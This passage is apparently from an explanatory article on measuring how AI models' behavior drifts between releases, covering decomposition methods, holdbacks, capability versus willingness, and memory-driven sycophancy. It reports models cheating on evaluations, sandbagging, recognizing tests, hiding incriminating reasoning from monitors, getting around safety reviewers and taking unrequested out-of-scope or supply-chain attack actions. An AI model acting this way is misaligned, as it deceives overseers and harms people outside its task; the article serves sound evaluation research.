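| March users to shared users, old model | 3.0% − 2.6% | +0.40 |
| Old model to new model, shared users | 2.65% − 3.0% | −0.35 |
| Shared users to June users, new model | 3.02% − 2.65% | +0.37 |

The steps involving users add up to +0.77, the same as Kitagawa's mix term. This method has an advantage when there are no ready-made groups. The tester trains a classifier to guess whether a message came from March or June, then weights each March message by the estimated probability that it came from June, and each June message by the estimated probability that it came from March. Messages that could have come from either month count most. A kind of message that appears only in June gets almost no weight in the middle step. It shows up in the last step, where a tester would look for behavior in situations the old model never faced.

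Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data and satellite images. In one test, they trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, deliberately leaving out education, which differs between the states they compared. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. Using the method, they correctly attributed much of the loss to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and a model that included education reached 70% in Maryland. A missing variable can also distort a drift report. If the classifier is given only the topic of a message, and users have become more insecure about the work they submit, the method will attribute the extra flattery to the model. The classifier should also be given only messages that the assistant could not have influenced, such as the opening one, because later messages partly depend on the assistant's earlier replies.

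### Rerunning old conversations

A developer that stores conversations can hold the users' messages constant by having both snapshots write the next reply to the same old messages, as in the OpenAI simulations described earlier. Any difference beyond noise then comes from the models. In the flattery example, rerunning March's conversations would show a fall of 0.32 points, regardless of any change in the mix of users.

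Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. GPT-5 graded the final reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies for four of them. The forecasts come from GPT-5.4 answering conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2.

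| Behavior | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

The forecast anticipated a tripling in misstated tool results and a large drop in needless questions, a habit similar to the one Composer developed. It was wrong about the direction of change in emotional reliance and in how often the model invented facts. The team froze these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release because it had been improving the method, but it did so before looking at the model's live rates.

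For 11 of the 20 behaviors, the forecast was more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.2's live rate would stay the same, but the preregistered test found no overall advantage. Among the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the forecast was more accurate for 8. This result is more relevant to drift, although a tester does not know beforehand which behaviors will change.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 rerun its own users' conversations and traced most of the largest errors to the artificial environment. Errors from using an earlier model's conversations were at most a factor of about 2.5, which is small for forecasting a rare behavior but could still hide a doubling of its rate.

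Because the simulated environment distorts the rates, evaluators have to run the old snapshot in it too. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 56.0 per 100,000 live but 37.6 in simulation. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5, nearly the same as GPT-5.2's. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's live rate would suggest that harassment had fallen by a third, but the live rate rose to 63.4.

Rerunning also becomes less realistic after the first reply. Suppose a user asks for a change to some code, the old snapshot asks which file she means, and she names it. If the tester gives the new snapshot only her first message, its reply is a fair sample of how it would have behaved. If he gives it the whole exchange up to her second message, she is answering a question that the new snapshot might never have asked. The new snapshot may also imitate the tone of the old one's replies. Continuing the conversation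 for several turns with the new snapshot's own replies would require another model to play the user.

Williams and colleagues sampled messages from anywhere in a conversation and generated one reply to each. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This is reassuring for most kinds of misbehavior, but flattery and emotional reliance can build up over a long conversation, and the single-turn forecast for emotional reliance was a third of the live rate. The researchers do not say whether conversation length explains the gap.

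### When the update changes the questions

People adjust to a new model, so an update can cause some of the change in the mix of messages they send. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants used a voice mode designed to be more engaging. When they could talk about anything, they made more small talk and asked fewer factual questions. If small talk draws more flattery, the new voice raises the overall rate of flattery even if its replies to any given message are no more flattering.

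*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how much users adapt. The researchers randomly assigned 1,893 people to one of three OpenAI image generation setups, without telling them which: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting their prompts. Everyone had at least ten attempts to recreate a target image, and software scored how closely each result resembled it. Weeks later, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3 and the DALL-E 3 prompts on DALL-E 2. They generated all the images at the same time so that a silent update could not affect the comparison. The table shows the gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 prompts run on DALL-E 2.

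| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for the old model | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for the new model | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Changing only the model improved results by 0.0084, and changing the prompts as well added another 0.0080. Rerunning old prompts, as OpenAI did with old conversations, would therefore have captured only about half of the release's effect. People given DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and the extra detail did little to improve the old model's results.

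The split again depends on the order. Changing the prompts first gains 0.0020, which could easily be chance, and changing the model then gains 0.0144. The model's share of the improvement is 88% in this order and 51% when the model changes first. Its gain is 0.0060 larger when the prompts change first. This is the interaction, a gain that appears only when the new prompts are used with the new model. No formula can assign it to one side, so a report should print all four cells.

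The effect was modest, about 0.19 standard deviations in total, and was measured on image quality in a single session of about 22 minutes. Chatbot users have months to adapt, and nobody knows whether the result would hold for flattery. The experiment also showed that a hidden change to the service can alter users' messages. GPT-4 rewrote participants' prompts without their knowledge, which removed 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3.

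### Keeping some users on the old snapshot

In a holdback, a random share of users keep the old snapshot while the rest get the new one. Both groups live through the same news, school terms and advertising campaigns, so the difference between them shows the effect of the update, including any effect on what people ask. Changes over time in how often the old snapshot shows the measured behavior reveal how the population is changing.

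The shift toward advice might have happened without the update, or the update might have caused half of it by giving warmer advice. In the second case, the users held back from the update would be evenly split between work and advice. The new snapshot has the same rate in June in both cases.

| Flattery rate | March | June, shift not caused by the update | June, half the shift caused by the update |
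|---|---|---|---|
| Users who keep the old snapshot | 2.6% | 3.40% | 3.00% |
| Users who get the new snapshot | 2.6% | 3.02% | 3.02% |
| Gap between them | 0 | −0.38 | +0.02 |

Kitagawa's formula, applied to March and June users of the new snapshot, gives +0.77 and −0.35 in both cases, and rerunning March's conversations gives −0.32 in both. Only the holdback distinguishes the two cases. In the last column, the new snapshot flatters less in every kind of conversation but leads users to have more of the conversations in which it flatters most, so the two effects nearly cancel. Applying the formula to the gap between the two arms, with the same group rates as before, gives +0.385 for the mix and −0.365 for the replies.

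Detecting a gap of 0.38 points with 80% probability takes about 34,000 conversations in each arm if conversations are independent. They are not quite independent, because one person may have many similar conversations. The developer should therefore assign people rather than conversations to arms, and calculate the margin of error from differences between people.

A/B tests like those at Cursor and OpenAI assign users in a similar way, but the results the companies have described concern how users reacted, and a short test gives people little time to change their habits. With a release every five hours, holdbacks for separate releases would soon overlap. A developer could instead freeze one snapshot for a month for, say, 2% of users. That would show the combined effect of the month's updates but not which update was responsible. The developer would also have to run an old model for longer,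 and the users in the frozen group would keep its faults after the developer had fixed them for everyone else.

### Without access to the traffic

Outside researchers cannot see private conversations or assign ChatGPT's users to snapshots, but they can rerun public conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, with users who got free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to the release of their chats. The conversations' age makes them less useful for predicting current behavior, but they are well suited to comparing snapshots because the questions stay the same.

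In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested at OpenAI how well public chat data predicts the live rates of model behaviors. They had five models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predicted rates were off by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95% of predictions fell within a factor of 11 of the live rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviors involving tool use or long tasks as for the others. WildChat has little of that kind of use, and two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

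Errors this large make it impossible to estimate a live rate closely enough to detect a doubling. For comparing models, Williams and colleagues found that rerunning WildChat correctly predicted which of two GPT-5 models would misbehave more in live use 63.9% of the time, a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. An outsider can defend a claim about what changed on a fixed set of conversations far more easily than a claim about what users now experience.

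To get closer to users' experience, an outsider can weight the results by published usage figures. OpenAI publishes the shares of ChatGPT messages by topic, users' stated age and type of first name. Suppose a researcher finds flattery in 1% of work conversations and 5% of others in WildChat. Weighting these rates by the 27% work and 73% non-work shares that Chatterji and colleagues reported for June 2025 gives an estimate of 3.9%. The researcher could update it with newer shares without running new tests. But the weights correct only for the categories they cover. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that self-expression made up 41% of the non-work conversations in WildChat's Australian portion, compared with 11% in OpenAI's global figures. Australians may differ somewhat from the rest of the world, but a researcher who weighted that portion only by work and non-work would count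 self-expression almost four times as heavily as in the global data.

Outsiders can also recruit their own users. If a provider still offers both snapshots through its API, a researcher can randomly assign participants to one or the other, let them talk freely, and then run everyone's opening messages on both. Jahani and colleagues paid $4 per person and an $8 bonus to the best fifth, or about $11,500 for the 2,059 people who started. People doing a paid task are not typical users, and a single session gives little evidence about habits that form over months. The design also stops working once the provider withdraws the old snapshot, so it is best run soon after a release.

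## Separating what a model can do from what it tends to do

Even if the users, questions and judge all stay the same, a rate of harmful outcomes can change for two reasons. The model may try to do harm more or less often, or it may have become better or worse at succeeding:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Suppose a developer gives a programming agent tasks that it could finish faster by opening a password file it has no permission to read.

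| | Runs with an attempt | Attempts that succeed | Runs with a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old snapshot | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| New snapshot | 5% | 60% | 3% |

The new snapshot tries to break in half as often, but each attempt is three times as likely to succeed, so break-ins rise by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). Because the two factors multiply, their ratios account for the whole change and leave no interaction term, whereas Kitagawa's method did.

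An old model can also look safe because it is incompetent. If it tries to break in on 30% of runs but only 1% of its attempts succeed, the developer sees break-ins in 0.3% of runs. If a new snapshot tries as often but succeeds in 40% of attempts, it breaks in on 12% of runs. The break-in rate is forty times higher, although the model's disposition to try has not changed. A developer who had recorded attempts would have known about the problem while break-ins were still rare.

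Attempts also take fewer runs to measure because they are more common. At the usual 80% power, detecting the fall in attempts shown in the table takes about 430 runs of each snapshot, while detecting the rise in break-ins takes about 3,800.

Attempt rate and success rate per attempt are imperfect measures of disposition and capability. Suppose the old snapshot made half its attempts on badly protected files, where it succeeded 40% of the time, and half on well-protected files, where it always failed. If the new snapshot stops trying to open the well-protected files, its success rate per attempt rises from 20% to 40% without any new skill. The attempt rate can also depend on skill, since an agent that never notices a file cannot try to open it.

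### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

An early dispute about drift concerned the difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The first version tested the models by asking whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse.

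All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March snapshot almost always called them prime and the June snapshot almost always called them composite. The default answer had changed, but neither snapshot was really checking. The March snapshot would list the possible divisors and then state, without doing the divisions, that none of them worked.

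The current version of the paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June figure fits the reply, because that snapshot labeled 98.7% of the numbers composite. The March figure is harder to explain, because if that snapshot still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must also have gotten about 70% of the composites right, which is far from always answering "prime."

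The choice of composites probably explains this. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that checked the last digit and otherwise guessed "prime" would score about as well as GPT-4 did in March.

The June snapshot had also stopped writing out its steps. The prompt told the models to think step by step, but GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. A second task shows how much this mattered. Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy" numbers lie in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

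| GPT-4's accuracy on happy numbers | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Told to think step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Not told to | 27.0% | 32.0% |

Without the instruction, the two snapshots performed about equally well. Nearly all of the drop occurred because the June snapshot didn't follow the instruction, which is a change in what the model tends to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability, and on the prime numbers they were right. But this doesn't show that the capability survived. To show that, someone would have had to find a prompt that made the June snapshot write out its steps, then check whether its accuracy recovered. A program built around the March snapshot's habits breaks whether the model lost the capability or only stopped using it, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that users may not care about the difference.

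The code test in the first version had a similar flaw. The June snapshot of GPT-4 wrapped its code in extra text, and the researchers counted a reply as a failure if it did not run exactly as written, without checking whether the code itself was correct.

### A capability score that depends on cheating

A change in GPT-4's habits looked like a loss of skill, but a model's habits can also make its skill hard to measure. In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, on the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons (METR, 2026). Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software, and its estimate of Sol's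 time horizon depended on how it counted the runs in which Sol cheated.

| Runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

Suppose a model tries a 16-hour task eight times. It cheats in five runs, solves the task honestly in two and fails honestly in one. Its success rate is 2/8 = 25% if cheating counts as failure, 2/3 = 67% if the cheating runs are discarded, and 7/8 = 88% if cheating counts as success. The 50% horizon is therefore below 16 hours if cheating counts as failure and above 16 hours under the other two rules.

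Each rule makes an assumption about what would have happened if the model had not cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed, which is too harsh if it could have solved the task without cheating. Discarding the runs where it cheated assumes that it cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. In METR's case, discarding them also left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long horizon. Counting cheating as success credits the model with being able to do the task when it may only be able to get around it.

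Now suppose the next snapshot has the same skill but never cheats, and solves the invented task in 67% of runs. Under METR's usual rule, its score rises from 25% to 67%, and someone tracking horizons would report a large gain in capability. Under the most generous rule, its score falls from 88% to 67%. Training a model to be more honest can therefore raise or lower its capability score, depending on the scoring rule.

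METR does not regard any of the three numbers as robust. Based on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It also thinks prompt wording affects how often a model cheats, so new instructions could change the horizon without any update to the model.

### When a model recognizes a test

Telling a test from real use is a capability, and it can change measured dispositions. Suppose a model recognizes a share $r$ of tests. It misbehaves at rate $h_k$ when it knows that it is in a test and at rate $h_u$ when it does not. The measured rate is

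$$M = r\,h_k + (1-r)\,h_u$$

If the model misbehaves 5% of the time when it recognizes a test and 20% of the time when it does not, then raising the share of tests it recognizes, $r$, from 10% to 50% lowers the measured rate from 18.5% to 12.5%. The rate in real use remains 20%.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that a model's reasoning mentioned being tested 2% of the time early in one training run and 20.6% of the time later on. If recognizing a test stopped all misbehavior, this increase would lower the measured rate of misbehavior by about a fifth, from $0.98\,h_u$ to $0.794\,h_u$, where $h_u$ is the rate when the model does not recognize the test. A drop of that size could be mistaken for a modest improvement from safety training. The drop could be larger if the model also recognized tests without mentioning it in its reasoning.

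Newer models mention being evaluated more often in their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Apollo's tests of Astra, the successor to Sol. With both models at the high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo warned that such low rates are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often recognized tests and the testers had little time. That caution is reasonable, but the formula suggests that the test recognition Astra expressed in its written reasoning cannot explain the whole difference. If Astra had recognized half the runs as tests and behaved perfectly in them, and had otherwise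 behaved like Sol, it would have falsified labels in about 18% of runs, roughly a hundred times the measured rate. For recognition to explain the whole difference, Astra must have recognized nearly every run of that scenario as a test, mostly without writing so.

OpenAI had Sol and Astra each write the next turn in 54,218 past programming sessions by its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged severe misbehavior in 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's, 53% fewer. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the sessions, and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI kept only the sessions where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags.

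This makes it less likely that recognition produced the improvement, but the check relies on what the models write. The monitor also judged misbehavior from the models' reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags may therefore be due to misbehavior becoming harder to detect. A drop in recognition is equally ambiguous. Forkast quotes Apollo's comment on Sol that a lower rate could mean either less awareness or awareness that is harder for evaluators to see.

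Recognition can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI notes that a model may be careless because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. Then $h_k$ is larger than $h_u$, and the test exaggerates the danger. Since nobody knows in advance which will be larger, the best evidence would come from varying how realistic a test looks while keeping the task the same. OpenAI took a step toward this by asking a model to pick the real session from pairs of one real session and one simulated with Astra. The model picked the simulated session 42.6% of the time. If the simulations were perfect, it would pick them 50% of the time.

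### Ways to separate the two

The simplest remedy is to score attempts separately from successes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). A language model read the full record of each run on AISI's hacking tests and marked any attempt to break the rules, whether or not it worked. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, attempt rates ran from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with Sol at 12.6%. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to try more often, and concluded that training affects how often models try to cheat more than capability does.

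A score based on outcomes would miss failed attempts, as an incident at AISI later that month shows. AI agents in its security tests took actions outside the limits of the exercise, some of them directed at real people and organizations. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, states that these attempts were unsuccessful, so scoring by outcome would have given every model a clean record. Counting attempts, AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs. Its breakdown implies that 9 of those were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 was among the 35 runs of Sol.

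Testers can only count the attempts they notice, and failed attempts leave less trace than successful ones. AISI calls its cheating rates lower bounds for this reason. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no written reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and that Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40%. If a new snapshot hides its attempts better, the measured attempt rate falls even if it tries just as often, so the rate still partly depends on capability. Testers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. When OpenAI looked for agents trying to contact other agents without being asked, Astra considered it in just under 4% of runs but arguably acted on it in only 0.2%.

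Another remedy is to measure skill on a variant that the developer has trained not to refuse. If the variant always tries and succeeds 60% of the time, and the released model causes harm in 3% of runs, then the released model is presumably trying in about 5% of them. This works only if the extra training did not change the variant's skills and the released model attempts tasks of the same difficulty. Fine-tuning often changes more than the developer intended. Outsiders rarely get such variants, although METR had access to a "railfree" version of Sol. A variant that never refuses may still cheat or deliberately underperform. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could underperform when prompted to, without its monitors detecting it.

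A tester with results from many models can instead hold capability fixed statistically. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to do so. It reduced models' results on general benchmarks to a single capability score and compared that score with their results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with capability, so a developer could report progress on safety after only making its model more capable.

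The adjustment fits a line that predicts a model's safety score from its capability score, for example 40 plus half the capability score, and measures how far each model's actual safety score is from that prediction.

| | Capability | Predicted safety | Actual safety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old snapshot | 60 | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| New snapshot | 80 | 80 | 78 | −2 |

The safety score has risen by 6 points, but the new snapshot is 4 points worse relative to what its capability predicts. Whether that counts as a decline depends on why safety scores and capability are correlated. If the benchmark tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, a model that knows more will do better, and adjusting for capability removes a real improvement for users. The adjustment makes more sense for behaviors such as flattery, which a model should not need more knowledge to avoid. The line used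 to predict safety scores from capability also depends on which models and capability tests were used to fit it. For two snapshots only hours apart, the fitting error could easily be larger than the difference between them.

Item response theory can give each model two positions, one for willingness $\theta_w$ and one for skill $\theta_s$. The version that matches the opening formula multiplies two curves:

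$$P(\text{harm}) = \sigma\big(a_w(\theta_w - b_w)\big) \times \sigma\big(a_s(\theta_s - b_s)\big)$$

For the agent in the first table, with both $a$ values set to 1, willingness fell by 0.75 logits and skill rose by 1.79. The more common two-dimensional model adds the two abilities inside a single curve, so one can make up for the other. That works for a math problem that a student can solve with either algebra or geometry, but it is wrong for harm because it implies that enough skill will make an unwilling model do damage.

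Outcomes alone cannot determine both a model's ability and its willingness, since a harm rate of 3% could come from 5% willingness and 60% ability or from 30% willingness and 10% ability. The tester also needs tasks that measure one factor separately, such as harmless versions of the harmful tasks. If the model solves 60% of the harmless versions, and they are as hard as the harmful ones, then its willingness on the harmful tasks is about 5%. Even then the estimation can fail, as it did on most of the small benchmarks described earlier. If the tester has recorded which tasks the model attempted, it is easier to fit one ordinary statistical model to the attempts and another to the successes among them.

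### An unfinished comparison of two OpenAI models

In September 2026, AISI published a comparison that calls for separating what a model can do from what it tends to do. AISI placed OpenAI's models in simulated security exercises and recorded whether they carried out a particular kind of serious action that nobody had requested. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an action in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

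These are completion rates, so they give only a lower bound on how often each model tried. Sol may have tried in 6.3% of runs or in many more. If Sol tried in 40% of runs and succeeded in 16% of those, while Astra tried in 30% and succeeded in 97%, the published figures would be about the same as they are now, but Astra would be the better behaved model.

A skill gap that large is plausible. On a different AISI test, a simulated company network with strong defenses, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But the September exercises had no real network. Other language models generated the responses to the agents' actions, so an agent's success depended partly on what those models generated.

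OpenAI's own tests, which count attempts, gave results in the opposite direction from AISI's. The figures are for the maximum reasoning setting, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in its products.

| Share of runs in which the model tried to | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| get around a safety reviewer that had refused a request | 5% | 0% |
| get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
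| attack a planted target outside its assignment | 55.4% | 0% |

Both sets of results can be right. Astra may try less often in general but succeed more often when it does, or it may try less in OpenAI's scenarios and more in AISI's. Telling which explanation is right would require both models' attempt rates in AISI's scenario, not just their completion rates.

One of AISI's results holds capability fixed because it comes from testing the same model, Astra, under two sets of instructions. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra showed the unrequested behavior in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The drop almost certainly reflects how often Astra tried. Astra also often asked for permission before acting, though it sometimes treated an automatic reply as consent.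 Help Net Security reports that Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked.

Even this comparison is hard to interpret, because AISI found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If Astra acted only when it was confident that nothing was real, the 12% figure overstates what it would do on a live network. AISI cannot yet rule this out, but it points to earlier incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then exceeded their limits.

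## Assistants that behave differently for each user

With the same weights, Astra took unrequested actions in 12% of runs under one set of instructions and 0.4% under another. Persistent memory has a similar effect, because it puts different text in front of each user's question. In the formula for a measured score, the context $c_t$ becomes $c_{u,t}$, a separate context for each user $u$. One snapshot can then have a different flattery rate for each user.

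### How a stored note reaches the model

Most memory systems have a language model pick out facts worth keeping from each conversation. One system, Mem0, then adds each fact to its database or uses it to update or delete an older entry. Another, A-Mem, links related notes, and other systems keep a running profile of the user in a text file.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, describe how most systems choose which notes to use. They turn the question and every note into embeddings, $q$ and $v_m$, and score how closely the two point in the same direction:

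$$S(q, v_m) = \frac{q \cdot v_m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert v_m\rVert}$$

The system copies the $k$ highest-scoring notes into the prompt, ahead of the question. Suppose a user's notes record that she is writing a novel, that she wants blunt criticism and that she is allergic to nuts. When she asks whether her first chapter works, the notes score .70, .45 and .05. If $k$ is 1, the prompt includes only the note about the novel. Raising $k$ to 2 adds the note about blunt criticism, which changes how the model responds to her.

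Developers can personalize an assistant by fine-tuning its weights for each user or by changing the prompt. According to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), personalizing through the prompt lets one model serve many people without a separate copy for each. Some systems that do this also use the records of similar users when a user has little history, so her assistant can change because of what other people wrote.

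Paula and colleagues simulated the fine-tuning approach, with three tasks standing in for successive users. They trained on 500 examples per task using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Arithmetic problems consistently moved the models' next-word probabilities further from the original than science questions or central-bank statements did. Two users who supply equal amounts of data could therefore end up with models that have drifted by very different amounts. Switching off the adapter restores the original model, which is a convenient reference for measuring drift. But removing the influence of a single example from a trained adapter is much harder than deleting a single note from a memory.

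### Two products with the same average

Suppose product A flatters every user in 5% of replies. Product B flatters 95% of its users in 2% of replies and the other 5% in 62%. Product B's average is also 5% (.95 × 2% + .05 × 62%).

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 5% | 5% |
| Median user | 5% | 2% |
| Average among the worst-affected 5% of users | 5% | 62% |
| Share of users above 20% | 0% | 5% |
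| Standard deviation between users | 0 | 13.1 points |

The last row is the square root of the between-user variance, which is the average squared gap between each user's true rate $p_u$ and the overall rate $\bar p$. For product B, the variance is .95 × .03² + .05 × .57² = .0171.

A tester sees only estimates of these rates. With 20 probes per user at a true rate of 5%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{.05 \times .95/20}$, or 4.9 points, so product A would seem to treat its users differently. About 75 in every 1,000 users would get three or more flattering replies and appear to have a rate of 15% or higher. The correction subtracts the variance that chance produces. For $U$ users with $n$ probes each, and with hats marking estimates,

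$$\hat\sigma_B^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{U-1}\sum_u(\hat p_u-\bar p)^2}_{\text{observed}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{U}\sum_u\frac{\hat p_u(1-\hat p_u)}{n-1}}_{\text{chance}}$$

On average this gives .0024 − .0024 = 0 for product A and .0186 − .0015 = .0171 for product B.

The formula assumes that each user gets a random sample from a large pool of probes. If every user gets the same 20 probes, and one always produces a flattering reply while the others never do, every user scores 5%. Chance then adds no spread, so the formula subtracts too much. A tester can avoid this by running the whole set twice for each user and calculating the covariance between the two sets of rates. Chance errors in the two runs are unrelated, so only real differences between users contribute to the covariance.

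To compare two users' assistants directly, a tester can use total variation, one of the distances for comparing snapshots. For a yes-or-no behavior, it is the gap between the two users' rates on each of the $Q$ probes, averaged over the probes:

$$D(u,v) = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q}\,|p_{u,q}-p_{v,q}|$$

If each user's flattery rate is the same on every probe, the rates for a lightly and a heavily flattered user of product B differ by .60, and the rates for two users picked at random differ by .057 on average. But with one reply per probe, two identical assistants that each flatter 5% of the time will disagree on 9.5% of probes. The tester therefore subtracts the disagreement between two runs with the same user's memory, as in energy distance, which leaves the squared gap between the rates.

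The number of users matters as much as the number of probes. By the rule of three, a study needs about 60 people to be 95% sure of including at least one person from a group that makes up 5% of users. With 10 people, it has a 60% chance of missing the group.

### The same probes with different memories

To find out what a memory does, a tester runs the same probes several times and changes only the text in front of them.

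| Text before the probe | Flattery (invented) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 5% |
| Another user's memory | 8% |
| The user's own memory | 12% |

In this example, memory adds 7 points. Three come from having anybody's personal details in the prompt, and four from the details being the user's own. Neutral text shows whether prompt length alone has an effect.

The tester should work on a copy of the memory and delete it afterwards. Otherwise the assistant may store the probes as facts about the user, and the test will cause drift. Saving a copy every month and running all the copies on one model snapshot shows how behavior changes as the memory grows. Running one copy on two snapshots shows the effect of the update between them. For example, an update that makes a model rely more on its notes could leave the flattery rate at 5% with an empty memory but raise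 it from 7% to 12% with real users' memories. A developer who tests only with an empty memory would miss this.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a large version of this comparison at Meta. They built 3,298 probes for 953 invented people, each containing a claim by the user, such as a false belief or an inflated view of their own work. A judge marked whether the model agreed when it should have corrected or qualified the claim. Placing the matching person's profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, averaged over 14 models. A past conversation, even one with a different person, also raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly. The judge matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples, but the people were invented and the probes were written to invite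 agreement.

Real user histories are harder to get than invented ones. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) collected them from 38 American college students, who used a chatbot for two weeks and made an average of 90 queries each. The study placed each student's history, or a memory profile made from it, before requests for personal advice and measured how often models avoided telling the person asking that they had done something wrong. With the profiles, this rate rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose by 25% with the full history but not with the profile, and it rose by 15% even with an invented history.

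A second test in the same study found that the effect differed between users of the same model. Students rated how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. The ratings rose by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only for students whose politics the model had inferred correctly. The inferences were somewhat accurate for 71% of students with GPT-4.1 Mini and 45% with Claude Sonnet 4, so an average over all students would understate the effect on those whose politics were inferred correctly.

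### Stored beliefs and flattery

Zhang and colleagues tested complete memory systems. They stored a user's beliefs in A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS or OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's computer, then asked 200 questions that called for an objective answer. GPT-4o-mini rated each reply from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, and a 3 or higher counted as a failure.

| Model | No memory | With memory, lowest to highest of four systems |
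|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 30.5% | 76.5–90.0% |
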